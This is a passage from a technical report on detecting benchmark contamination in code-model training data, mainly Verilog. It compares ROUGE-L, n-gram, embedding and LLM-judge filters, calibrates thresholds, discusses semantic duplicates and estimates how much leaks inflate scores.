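Xin's precision and recall figures are enough to calculate what each step down in the cosine threshold adds. The counts below are estimates for all the held-out candidate pairs, scaled up from the labelled pairs.

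| Change in cosine threshold | Real matches added | False matches added | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 to 0.95 | 139 | 5 | 97% |
| 0.95 to 0.90 | 107 | 127 | 46% |
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 39 | 870 | 4% |
| 0.85 to 0.80 | 9 | 1,165 | 0.8% |

Almost all the pairs scoring between 0.95 and 0.98 were real matches. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.98 loses 139 correct removals and avoids only 5 incorrect ones. The lexical test's false matches, about 55 of them, remain and make up a larger share of all removals.

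The same arithmetic shows that no cosine threshold could have met the 90% target. On the calibration part, the lexical test alone made about 285 false matches, and there were only about 235 real matches to find. If $T$ is the number of real matches and $F_{\text{lex}}$ the number of false ones from the lexical test, then even a perfect second test can't raise the precision of the combined rule above

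$$\frac{T}{T+F_{\text{lex}}}=\frac{235}{235+285}\approx 45\%$$

Xin did not test cosine similarity on its own, so we cannot judge it by the failure to reach 90%. The result still shows that developers should measure each part of a combined rule separately before tuning any of them.

*QCBench* (2025), a chemistry benchmark with 350 questions, shows the same pattern in its contamination check, which combines n-grams with a fuzzy text comparison. As the fuzzy threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the number of suspected items fell from 26 to 13. The fuzzy comparison found nothing from 0.7 upward, so the remaining 13 must have come from the n-gram check, and no fuzzy threshold could have removed them.

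Joining two tests with "and" has the opposite effect. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes rejecting a training example only if it shares a 13-gram with a benchmark item and also has an LCS ratio of at least 0.60. The final check rejected just 23 examples. A rule like this removes fewer examples by mistake but misses every copy that doesn't meet both conditions, such as the half adder with all its names replaced.

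### How developers usually set the cut-off

Some developers choose a threshold by plotting the scores. Zhao and colleagues show a histogram with a line at 0.5, and *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), a study of machine translation, presents histograms of overlap scores and removes test items above 0.7. A histogram shows how many items a threshold would remove, but not how many of them are contaminated. If there were 200 leaks among 165,000 modules, they would make up about 0.1% of the plot and probably be invisible.

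Reading examples of matches is a better way to choose the threshold. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) did this for a cybersecurity chat model in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*. They began with a cosine threshold of 0.75 and found that security texts score high against each other just because they share vocabulary. For example, a benchmark question about the risk of comparing two strings with `==` in a security check matched a general explanation of `==` and `===` in JavaScript. They raised the threshold to 0.8 and judged that this removed many such matches and kept the real ones. They also flagged items if 8-gram matches covered more than half of the tokens, and had a language model judge a subset of the high-scoring pairs.

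Their HumanEval results show how much a cosine threshold can overstate contamination. The table gives the share of HumanEval problems with a match in each of five general training sets. The 8-gram rule found no matches in any of the five.

| Training set | Flagged by cosine | Confirmed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 100% | 46.3% |
| Tülu 2 | 76.2% | 23.8% |
| WizardLM | 71.3% | 3.0% |
| Alpaca | 58.5% | 12.8% |
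| Open-Platypus | 57.3% | 1.8% |

On the same benchmark and with the same method, the judge confirmed almost half of the flagged problems for Tülu 3 but only about 3% for Open-Platypus. Some of the difference may come from pairs the judge never saw. Even so, someone who read examples from only one of these training sets would have misjudged the threshold's precision on the other.

Weerawardhena and colleagues also set an upper limit, ignoring pairs with a cosine above 0.95 because exact matching should already have caught them. A copy with one changed word could score 0.97 without being an exact match, and then only the 8-gram rule could find it. Their method has no measured recall either, nor does that of *Olmo 3*, which balanced precision and recall by repeatedly reading examples.

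Other developers remove everything doubtful, as Savenkov did with CIDR. This is reasonable when the filter flags one file in 450, but it would be harder to justify if a low ROUGE-L threshold flagged a fifth of a Verilog dataset.

*SynthSentry* (2026), which describes a way to detect machine-written text in training data, sets its threshold using an acceptable false-alarm rate chosen in advance. The method scores known clean text that wasn't used to build the detector, then places the threshold so that only that share of the samples scores above it. Developers of Verilog models could do the same with modules that nobody could have copied from the benchmark, such as code older than HDLBits. If 0.5% of those modules score above 0.72, a threshold of 0.72 should remove about 0.5% of similar clean code. This needs no labelling, but it doesn't measure how many leaks the filter finds.

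### Thresholds tested on code

No published study seems to have varied a ROUGE-L threshold on code and measured precision and recall at each value. Two studies have done something similar with other scores.

*TRACER*, by Di, Huang and Zhang (2026), compares task descriptions from HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench (a benchmark of contest problems) with three sets of fine-tuning data. Two of the researchers labelled 765 pairs, all with an embedding similarity above 0.5. They used 225 to tune the thresholds and 540 to test them. They report F1, which combines precision and recall the way ROUGE-L combines its two fractions at $\beta=1$.

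| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching (BM25), threshold 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Program similarity, threshold 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Embedding similarity, one tuned threshold | Not given | Not given | 0.58 |
| TRACER, two thresholds and a judge | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

All three single thresholds did badly, even after tuning on similar data. Under the study's definition, about 49% of the test pairs are contaminated, so a filter that flagged every pair would have an F1 of about 0.66 on the contaminated class, slightly higher than the F1 of any of the three thresholds.

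TRACER sets two thresholds. It treats pairs at 0.9 or above as duplicates and pairs at 0.6 or below as unrelated, and uses a language model to check the rest. Di and colleagues chose 0.6 to keep recall above 90% on the tuning pairs, and 0.9 because more than 90% of the pairs above it were true duplicates. The two thresholds cut the number of pairs to check from 171,654 to 13,489, and the GPT-5 cost from about \$1,636 to \$129.

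Their definition of contamination is too broad for deciding what to delete. It includes pairs with "shared logic", such as finding the longest string in a list and finding the longest string with ties broken alphabetically. Of the 540 test pairs, 128 have this label, 108 are variants of the same problem, and only 29 are functionally identical. If only those 29 counted as contaminated, the share of contaminated pairs would be 5% instead of 49%, and the precision of every method would be much lower. Precision figures are therefore hard to interpret unless the developers also say what they counted as a match.

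The other study, *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, avoids labels and chooses thresholds by their effect on a model's score. For each threshold, it compares the model's score on the whole benchmark with its score on the items below the threshold. If the flagged items really helped the model, the score without them should be lower. The study then picks the threshold with the highest

$$z=\frac{\text{score on all items}-\text{score on clean items}}{\sigma/\sqrt{N}}$$

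where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the item scores and $N$ is the number of clean items. The denominator discourages thresholds that leave very few clean items, where the difference may be luck.

For the score that uses only the longest matching run, the best thresholds were 0.10 to 0.12 on HumanEval and 0.08 on MBPP. The best thresholds ranged from 0.13 to 0.40 on two sets of general-knowledge questions, where other overlap scores worked best for some models. Thresholds varied much more between benchmarks than between models on the same benchmark, and the paper recommends choosing one for each benchmark.

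A threshold of 0.10 is too low for ROUGE-L, on which unrelated Verilog modules already score around 0.4. The method also needs a trained model, and it measures only correlation. Problems with familiar wording may be easier, which would lower the score on the clean items even without a leak. The method also has little statistical power on small benchmarks. If a model solves half of VerilogEval's 156 problems and half of the problems are clean, the standard error of the score on the clean half is 5.7 percentage points, so only a difference of about 11 points or more could be distinguished from chance. The models in the study, Llama 1 and Pythia, are several generations old.

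### Calibrating a ROUGE-L threshold

Developers can choose a threshold for their own data with a few days of labelling. They first choose one tokeniser, delete comments, and score every training module against every benchmark solution, recording each module's highest score and the solution that produced it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open Nvidia models, describes building the benchmark side of the comparison once and sharing it across all runs, which also keeps scores from different runs comparable.

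The team choosing the threshold writes down what counts as contamination before reading any pairs. For Verilog, the rule has to cover versions of the benchmark's circuit with a different width or different port names, and larger designs that contain the circuit. Two people then label a random sample of pairs from each score band without seeing the scores. The following example uses invented numbers for a set of 165,000 modules.

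| Highest ROUGE-L | Modules | Pairs labelled | Contaminated | Estimated leaks in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 120 | 60 | 48 | 96 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 400 | 100 | 12 | 48 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 1,500 | 100 | 2 | 30 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 6,000 | 200 | 1 | 30 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Below 0.5 | 136,980 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated number of contaminated modules in each band is the band's number of modules times the contaminated share of the sample. Adding up the bands from the top gives the effect of each threshold. The last two columns show the weighted total of errors, counting each false removal as 1 and each missed leak as 20 or 100.

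| Threshold | Modules removed | Leaks removed | Precision | Recall | Cost, k = 20 | Cost, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 | 96 | 80% | 47% | 2,184 | 10,824 |
| 0.8 | 520 | 144 | 28% | 71% | **1,576** | 6,376 |
| 0.7 | 2,020 | 174 | 9% | 85% | 2,446 | **4,846** |
| 0.6 | 8,020 | 204 | 3% | 100% | 7,816 | 7,816 |
| 0.5 | 28,020 | 204 | 0.7% | 100% | 27,816 | 27,816 |

The best threshold is 0.8 if a leak is as bad as 20 false removals, and 0.7 if it is as bad as 100. The formula from the start of this section gives the same answer without the totals. At $k=20$, a band is worth removing if more than 4.8% of it is contaminated, which is true of every band above 0.8. At $k=100$, the limit falls to 1%, so the band from 0.7 to 0.8, which is 2% contaminated, is also worth removing.

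The recall figures are much less certain than they look. The estimate of 30 leaks between 0.6 and 0.7 is based on one labelled pair, and another sample could easily have contained none, or three. Below 0.5, all 200 sampled pairs were clean, but that is consistent with a contamination rate of up to 1.5%, or about 2,000 leaks in 136,980 modules. Labelling more random pairs would take too long. Searching where leaks are likely is more efficient, for example among long files with a high-scoring window or files that share a long n-gram with a benchmark solution. Developers should count those pairs separately because they are not a random sample of the band.

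Using a language model as a judge can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose the developers delete everything above 0.9 and have the model compare each of the 7,900 modules between 0.6 and 0.9 with its closest benchmark solution. If it flags 95% of the leaks and 2% of the clean modules, the whole process removes 379 modules, 199 of them leaks, for a precision of 53% and a recall of 98%. When each missed leak counts as much as $k$ clean modules removed, the weighted error is 280 at $k=20$ and 680 at $k=100$, well below that of any single threshold. At the price Di and colleagues paid, about one cent per pair, the judge would cost around \$75.

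The instructions given to the judge matter as much as the choice of model. Di and colleagues also ran an older detection method with GPT-5 as the judge. Its precision was 100%, but its recall was only 17%, compared with 91% for their own method with the same model. Part of the gap comes from their broad definition of contamination. Developers should therefore test the judge on the pairs they have already labelled, and have a person read the cases it can't classify. *daVinci-Prover* left approximate matches to manual review and automatically deleted only confirmed ones.

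After choosing a threshold, a team should test it on a benchmark it did not use for calibration. A team that calibrated on VerilogEval could label about a hundred RTLLM matches and compare the precision on the two benchmarks. If precision is much lower on RTLLM, the team should report that result and calibrate again with new labels. If it adjusts the threshold until the RTLLM result looks good, RTLLM is no longer an independent test.

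Finally, the developers publish the settings and a log of what they removed. Xin released the labels and every rule's removal decisions, and *L20-Edu-135M* gives the number of rejected examples for each benchmark. A useful log for Verilog would list each removed file, the benchmark problem it matched, the score and any label. It should identify the problems by number, because a later crawl could collect their full text from a public log.

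### One threshold for short and long items

A single threshold is usually too low for short benchmark items and too high for long ones. Unrelated short modules can score above 0.8, as the half subtractor did. Two unrelated 50-line designs rarely score near that, so a score of 0.6 between two designs of that length is much stronger evidence of copying.

One solution is to give each benchmark item its own threshold, based on how clean modules score against it. Suppose clean modules average 0.50 against a short multiplexer, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 0.35 against a long processor design, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A threshold four standard deviations above the average is 0.90 for the multiplexer and 0.51 for the processor. If the scores followed a normal distribution, each threshold would remove about five of 165,000 clean modules. Real scores will include more extreme values,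 so it is safer to set the threshold from the actual scores of clean code. *K2-Horizon* follows the same idea in applying a stricter rule to short items.

For a benchmark as small as VerilogEval, developers could skip the threshold and instead list the ten closest training modules for each of the 156 problems. Reading all 1,560 pairs at 30 seconds each would take 13 hours. If most of the ten modules for a problem are copies, developers could continue down that problem's list until they stop finding any. Ranking modules separately for each problem also adjusts for length, because each module is compared only with others that matched the same problem.

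Neither method helps with the shortest problems, because many people will independently write the same line to reverse eight bits. Chesnokov and Mingazov similarly found identical short titles with no sign of copying. A training file with that line contains the benchmark's answer whether or not anyone copied it, so the file is contaminated by a strict definition. But removing every such file would remove an ordinary piece of Verilog from the training data. Di and colleagues leave trivial tasks out of their contamination counts, which excluded 19% of the pairs their method had flagged. For a Verilog benchmark, it may be better to keep the files and report the score with and without the trivial problems.

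## Copies that text matching misses

Even a good threshold detects only copies that score higher than ordinary code, and many copies score no higher. A student may rename the signals in a benchmark solution before uploading it, or rewrite the logic. A language model asked for new training problems may return an old one with a different story and a different answer. These copies are semantic duplicates, which state the same problem or solution in different words or code.

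### Five rewrites of one multiplexer

The multiplexer from the earlier examples chooses between its inputs with the line `assign out = sel ? b : a;`. The simplest rewrite replaces every name:

```verilog
module pick(input x, input y, input s, output z);
  assign z = s ? y : x;
endmodule
```

As with the half adder, replacing every name leaves no 5-gram in common and a ROUGE-L of 0.65.

Someone can also restructure the logic, for example by turning the one-line choice into an if statement:

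```verilog
module pick(input x, input y, input s, output reg z);
  always @(*) begin
    if (s) z = y;
    else z = x;
  end
endmodule
```

This version scores 0.44, so a filter with the usual 0.5 threshold keeps it. With the original names, it would score 0.69 and share 41% of the original's 5-grams. However, all of those 5-grams are in the module's opening line, and the AND gate shares most of that line.

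A translation into VHDL keeps even less of the text:

```vhdl
entity mux2 is
  port (a, b, sel : in std_logic; y : out std_logic);
end mux2;
architecture rtl of mux2 is
begin
  y <= b when sel = '1' else a;
end rtl;
```

The output needs a new name because `out` is a reserved word in VHDL. The score is 0.38, and it would be even lower if the example included the lines that load VHDL's standard library.

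In the fourth rewrite, the problem changes as well. Suppose the benchmark asks for "a multiplexer that outputs b when sel is 1 and a otherwise". A training prompt might read "Two switches feed one lamp. The pick signal selects which switch controls it." The two descriptions have no words in common, and the answer uses a different idea:

```verilog
module lamp(input [1:0] switches, input pick, output light);
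  assign light = switches[pick];
endmodule
```

Finally, a project can spread the solution over several files:

```verilog
// gate.v
module gate(input d, input en, output q);
  assign q = d & en;
endmodule

// pick.v
module pick(input x, input y, input s, output z);
  wire p, q;
  gate g0(x, ~s, p);
  gate g1(y, s, q);
  assign z = p | q;
endmodule
```

The table compares the code in each file with the original, without comments and with every symbol counted as a token.

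| Training file | 5-gram coverage | ROUGE-L | Filter at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All names replaced | 0% | 0.65 | Removes |
| Names replaced, logic restructured | 0% | 0.44 | Keeps |
| VHDL translation | 0% | 0.38 | Keeps |
| Reworded problem, new solution | 0% | 0.49 | Keeps |
| Several files: `gate.v` | 0% | 0.55 | Removes |
| Several files: `pick.v` | 0% | 0.39 | Keeps |
| Unrelated AND gate | 64% | 0.85 | Removes |

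The filter removes `gate.v`, which is only an AND gate, but keeps `pick.v`, which performs the selection. A threshold low enough to catch every rewrite would have to be below 0.38, and it would also remove unrelated Verilog, which scores around 0.4.

Splitting a solution lowers the score even if nobody changes a word. When a project divides an $n$-token solution equally among $k$ files, each file scores at most

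$$F=\frac{2(n/k)}{n+n/k}=\frac{2}{k+1}$$

With three files this is exactly 0.5, so a filter that removes files above 0.5 keeps all three.

Developers can avoid this by filtering whole projects. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weights code model, describes this approach for SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real repositories. The team removed every training environment built from one of those repositories. It then compared the code changes in the remaining tasks with those in the benchmark, line by line, and found no pair with a Jaccard similarity of 0.2 or more. A Verilog team could similarly drop any repository whose name or documentation mentions HDLBits.

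### How quickly edits reduce n-gram overlap

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CODECLEANER*, measured the effect of such edits on real code. Their tool rewrites test code so that it no longer matches what a model saw in training, but the same edits would hide a training file from a filter. Across 384 Python methods from The Stack, an average of 87% of each method fell inside 50-grams that also occur in the corpus. After the tool renamed variables, swapped if and else branches, exchanged for and while loops and made several other changes that preserve a program's behaviour, the average fell to 22%. For 324 larger classes, it fell from 66% to 32%.

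One function from the scikit-learn library had an overlap of 41%. Renaming three variables from the `current_row` style to the `currentRow` style cut the overlap to 21%, and swapping the two branches of an if statement brought it to zero.

These falls are steep partly because 50-grams are so long. The tool also standardised quotation marks, spacing and brackets before most of the other edits, which accounted for much of the fall. A filter that normalises code the same way would miss fewer copies. In Java, where the team tried only four edits, the most effective lowered the overlap only from 98% to 81%.

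Some edits hid code from the search without making it less predictable to the models. Cao and colleagues measured how predictable each method was to four code models before and after editing. Renaming made the code clearly less predictable, but reordering the conditions in an `and` or `or` expression made it slightly more predictable on average, even though the n-gram overlap dropped.

### The rephrased HumanEval of 2023

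Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed that a model can learn a benchmark's answers from rewritten copies. They used a strong language model to rewrite HumanEval in Python with different names, style and implementations, and also translated it into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java. They fine-tuned two CodeLlama models on these copies and tested them on the original problems.

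| Fine-tuning data | CodeLlama 7B, pass@1 | CodeLlama 13B, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| Rewritten Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| C translation | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| All five translations | 59.8% | 67.1% |
| HumanEval itself | 100% | 100% |

With rewritten Python, the larger model scored above the paper's figure of 67.0% for GPT-4. The C translation helped much less, but 12 points is still a large gain from files that share almost no text with the test. These are extreme cases because the fine-tuning data consisted only of the benchmark. In a real corpus, a few rewritten problems would be mixed with millions of other files.

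Yang and colleagues also searched existing datasets and found rewritten versions of 26 HumanEval problems in a 2.4 GB sample of StarCoder's training data. Zhou and colleagues had confirmed only three by searching for text overlap. But one of the problems Yang's team flagged in another dataset, CodeAlpaca, asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, which is so simple that someone could easily have written it without copying.

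### Detectors that compare structure or meaning

Plagiarism checkers for code compare structure and ignore names. A parser turns each program into a syntax tree, which records, for example, that an assignment has a target and an expression. One measure of the distance between two trees is the smallest number of nodes to insert, delete or change to turn one into the other. Computing it exactly takes time that grows with roughly the cube of the tree's size, so practical tools first flatten the program into a list of tokens. *MLE-bench* (2024) describes Dolos as cutting this list into overlapping runs of 23 tokens by default and scoring two files by the share of runs they have in common. According to *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024), JPlag tries to cover one program's list with pieces of the other's.

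Both tools need little compute and handle renaming well. They work less well on restructured programs and help little with code translated into another programming language, because each language has its own grammar. Replacing every name with a placeholder raises the renamed multiplexer's ROUGE-L score from 0.65 to 1.0, but it also raises the AND gate's score from 0.85 to 0.92.

Comparing syntax trees can miss a copy that plain text matching finds. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell et al., 2024) gives the example of a benchmark solution that scores 91 on text similarity but 0 with Dolos, which compares syntax trees, because most of the solution is commented out in the training file. Deleting comments before computing ROUGE-L can miss such copies too, so developers who do this should search the comments separately.

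Embeddings compare meaning. The cosine similarity of two texts with vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Yang and colleagues tested two embedding models on 100 pairs of original and rewritten HumanEval problems and 100 random pairs. On rewritten Python, the models' F1 scores were 0.90 and 0.94. On C they fell to 0.44 and 0.77, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. A 10-gram search scored 0 on both languages, partly because the rewriting procedure checked each version with a detector such as n-gram overlap and tried again if the detector flagged it.

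A language model judge gave the best results in that test, with an F1 of at least 0.97 in every language. But the clean pairs were random, and random pairs are much easier to reject than similar but different programs, such as a half subtractor and a half adder. Di and colleagues tested only pairs that were already similar and found more variation. Across seven combinations of benchmark and training set, F1 ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 with GPT-5 as the judge and from 0.54 to 0.86 with the much smaller Qwen3-14B. The smaller model did slightly better than GPT-5 on one combination, which paired MBPP with one of the training sets.

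Judging all 25.7 million pairs of CodeV modules and VerilogEval problems would cost about \$257,000 at one cent each, so developers use cheaper scores to choose which pairs to judge. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a recent version of this approach, which cuts each text into overlapping 512-byte pieces and embeds them so that a long text can't dilute a short match. For each benchmark question, it selects the 20 training items with the highest combined score and the top two on each separate score. Claude Opus 4.6 then judges those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 or an n-gram overlap of at least 0.5. With about 25 candidates per problem, VerilogEval would need 3,900 judgments, costing around \$39.

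The fixed number of candidates works when leaks are rare, but if a problem has hundreds of copies, one pass leaves most of them in place. The Nemotron team also compares only the user's request or the prompt, so it wouldn't find a benchmark solution that answers a different-looking request.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used embeddings and a judge to search a much larger collection. They chose Olmo 3's training data because it is public. They embedded a random 1% of the pre-training data and all the data from three later training stages, about 260 GB of text in total. The embedding took two days on eight H100 GPUs.

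At that speed, embedding all of the pre-training data would take around 38,000 GPU-hours, while a set the size of CodeV's would take about one. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) calls the cost of embedding large datasets prohibitive, which is fair for a university group but less so for a company that trains large models.

For each benchmark problem and each of five datasets, Spiesberger and colleagues took the 0.1% of training items with the highest cosine similarity. They gave Gemini 3 Flash either the top 100 of these or a random 100 to judge. It counted a pair as a duplicate if both items set the same task, if the training task included the benchmark task, or if the training item supplied the key idea. A stronger Gemini model then checked the flagged pairs. The team also labelled 190 pairs by hand. Gemini 3 Flash accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that people had rejected. It missed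 30% of the CodeForces pairs and 17% of the MBPP pairs in which the training task included the benchmark task, so the totals are more likely to be too low than too high under this definition.

At least one semantic duplicate was found for 76% of 468 CodeForces problems and for 100% of the MBPP test problems. The CodeForces figure depended on how many of the closest matches were checked, since only 28% of its problems had a duplicate as their single closest match.

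The team then ran published decontamination methods on the pairs it had found. No method removed more than 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs or 0.3% of the MBPP pairs, and all of them together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. Olmo's developers had already filtered the data, so these pairs had survived at least one text filter, and the rates are weak evidence of how many plain copies such filters remove. In a separate comparison, cosine similarity usually distinguished artificial duplicates from other pairs better than ROUGE-L did.

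Spiesberger and colleagues also sorted 2,350 of the pairs by how the training item related to the benchmark problem.

| Training item | CodeForces pairs | MBPP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Same problem, reworded | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same problem in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same problem in another natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
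| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only the pairs in the first four rows are the same problem, and they make up 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. The 76% and 100% figures therefore depend heavily on a broad definition of a copy. For example, one MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a string, and its match is to find the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. Both have the same textbook solution, but few people would call one a copy of the other.

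Even when a matched pair sets the same task, the training sample may not contain a usable answer. The judge matched MBPP's problem on the volume of a sphere with a C function that multiplies by `(4/3)`. In Python that is about 1.33, but C rounds the division down to 1, so the function returns the wrong volume.

### Training on semantic duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how training on duplicates affects scores on three benchmarks: MBPP, the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, and the murder mysteries in MuSR, where the model has to identify the culprit. They split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original problems from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers for the training examples. They also tested on HumanEval to check whether gains on MBPP carry over to a related benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent.

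| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, seen half | MuSR, unseen half | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar items that weren't duplicates | – | 68.6 | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The gain of 22 points is on murder mysteries, where Olmo improved as much on unseen problems as on seen ones. It had evidently learned how to solve this type of mystery rather than memorising answers. Its score on a second mystery benchmark stayed flat, although it was close to chance there. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely raised accuracy, and one heavily altered version lowered it by almost nine points.

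On MBPP, exact copies raised the score on the seen half by 17 points, and semantic duplicates raised it by 9. The 7-point gain on the unseen half is about one and a half standard errors, treating the two scores as independent, so it could be chance. Semantic duplicates also raised the HumanEval score by 12 points, which looks more like ordinary learning of Python than a leak.

The MuSR result is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Olmo's data contained no murder mysteries of this kind, so the "similar items" weren't mysteries either. The comparison can't show whether duplicates of the benchmark had an effect that newly written mysteries, with answers by Claude, would not have had.

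The team also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. In the MBPP search, 40% of the top 0.1% of matches were duplicates, which suggests about 4 duplicates of each problem per 10,000 training items. They applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen mysteries than models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo, the gap appeared only late in training, and part of it came from a drop in the score of the model trained without duplicates.

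### A HumanEval problem in KodCode

In *ReMaRL*, Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case of copying in KodCode, a set of synthetic programming problems. They wanted to use about 10,000 of these problems for reinforcement learning and first checked them against their test benchmarks. One was a near-duplicate of HumanEval problem 117. Both ask for a function `select_words(s, n)` that returns the words with exactly n consonants, and both use "Mary had a little lamb" with n = 4 as an example. The solutions differ, so a filter that compares only code could easily miss the match. The shared example is also too short to produce a 13-gram match on its own if the filter counts only words.

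Shibaev and colleagues removed the problem and 155 others from their training data. They warn against counting all 156 as leaks, because the group includes uncertain matches and common exercises. They also inspected the published code of other projects that train on KodCode. One project keeps any problem with at least three tests, so the HumanEval near-duplicate, which has six, passes its filter.

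### Where contamination ends

Two people are unlikely to independently invent the same function name, nursery rhyme and number. But thousands of people have set the exercise of summing the integers from 1 to n without having seen HumanEval. Researchers disagree about whether such an exercise belongs in the training data of a model that will be tested on HumanEval.

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the benchmark item, even if someone wrote it independently. The argument for this definition is that a model gets the same practice from an independent exercise as from a copy. In either case, a high score gives little evidence that the model can solve problems unlike those in its training data.

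The argument for keeping files with the bit-reversal line is that common exercises are common because programmers need them, and a Verilog model should know how to write a multiplexer. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a version of this objection, that developers may aim to include all common tasks in training. They reply that developers should then say so, and that filling the gaps between familiar examples may not work as well as real generalisation.

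In 2023, Yang and colleagues found training and test problems in a maths benchmark that differed only in their numbers, but they left open whether such problems count as contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) evaluates exact, semantic-level and domain-level contamination separately rather than applying a single definition.

The meaning of the score depends on whether developers remove independent exercises. If they do, the benchmark estimates how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks. MBPP can hardly serve that purpose for a model trained on public code, since every problem has a semantic duplicate. If developers keep the exercises, the benchmark measures skill at familiar tasks, which is useful to an engineer who mostly needs standard circuits but gives little information about how the model would handle a novel design. Keeping them also makes models harder to compare, because one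 may have trained on far more similar tasks than another.

After matching up the port names, a Verilog team could run VerilogEval's tests on the training modules to find every module that behaves like a benchmark solution, however different the text. But the tests would not show which modules were copied, because an independently written multiplexer would pass as well as a copied one. The phi-1 team at Microsoft took a more direct approach by removing exercises similar to the benchmark problems and retraining the model.

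For Verilog, the most practical rule is probably to remove training items that share arbitrary details with a benchmark problem, such as an unusual specification or constant or the same test values, and to keep ordinary multiplexers.

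## How much contamination raises scores

A leaked problem raises a model's score only if the model would otherwise have failed it. Let $c$ be the share of benchmark problems that leaked, $q$ the model's pass rate on them, and $p$ the rate the same model would have reached on them without the leak. If the leak doesn't affect the other problems, then

$$\text{inflation}=c\,(q-p)$$

Suppose 10% of a benchmark leaked ($c = 0.1$), and the model solves 95% of the leaked problems but would have solved only 60% of them unseen. The inflation is 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.6), or 3.5 percentage points. On VerilogEval, 10% is about 16 problems. Because $c$ is a fraction of the benchmark and not of the training set, the solutions to those 16 problems could make up as little as 0.01% of a training set the size of CodeV's.

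For comparison, a model that solves 60% of 156 problems has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{156}}\approx 3.9 \text{ points}$$

The inflation is therefore slightly smaller than the uncertainty from having only 156 problems. It still matters when developers compare models, because a leak nearly always raises the scores of the models that trained on the leaked files without helping the others, whereas an unusually easy set of problems helps every model tested on it.

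The inflation can't exceed $c(1-p)$, so a model that already does well has less to gain. With the same $c$ and $q$, the inflation would be 6.5 points if $p$ were 0.3 and 0.5 points if $p$ were 0.9. The formula also leaves out any improvement that training on the leaked problems brings on the rest of the benchmark. That improvement can be large. For example, training Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of some murder mysteries raised its score on the others.

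Developers can measure $q$ directly and estimate $c$ by searching the training data, but $p$ is hard to determine because nobody can test a contaminated model as if it had never seen the problems.

### Scoring only the clean problems

The cheapest approach is to drop the leaked problems and compute the score again. If the model solves a share $r$ of the clean problems, the score falls by

$$(1-c)\,r+c\,q-r=c\,(q-r)$$

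This equals the inflation only if the leaked problems are as hard as the clean ones. The fall overstates the inflation if the leaked problems are easier, because $p$ is then higher than $r$, and understates it if they are harder.

Riddell and colleagues used this approach in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*. They searched two public training sets for the reference solutions of HumanEval and of MBPP's 500 test problems. The sets were the GitHub part of The Pile, a general text collection, and the Python part of StarCoderData, the filtered portion of The Stack used to train the StarCoderBase models.

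They slid a window as long as the solution over each file, one character at a time, and computed an edit-distance similarity from 0 to 100 at every position. This avoids the length ceiling that limits whole-file ROUGE-L, but they estimated that searching StarCoderData's Python files for MBPP alone takes 520,000 hours of processor time. They then also scored the 500 best matches for each problem with the plagiarism checker Dolos and kept the higher of the two scores. They counted a problem as seen if its best match scored 100.

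By this measure, StarCoderData contained 18.9% of HumanEval and 20.8% of MBPP, and The Pile contained 12.2% and 3.6%. Removing the seen problems lowered the largest StarCoderBase model's score from 30.5% to 22.6% on HumanEval and from 41.6% to 33.8% on MBPP. Riddell and colleagues also report scores after removing every problem with a match above 90 or above 80, which can be used to calculate how the model did at each level of similarity.

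| Best match in StarCoderData | MBPP problems | Solved | HumanEval problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104 | 71% | 31 | 65% |
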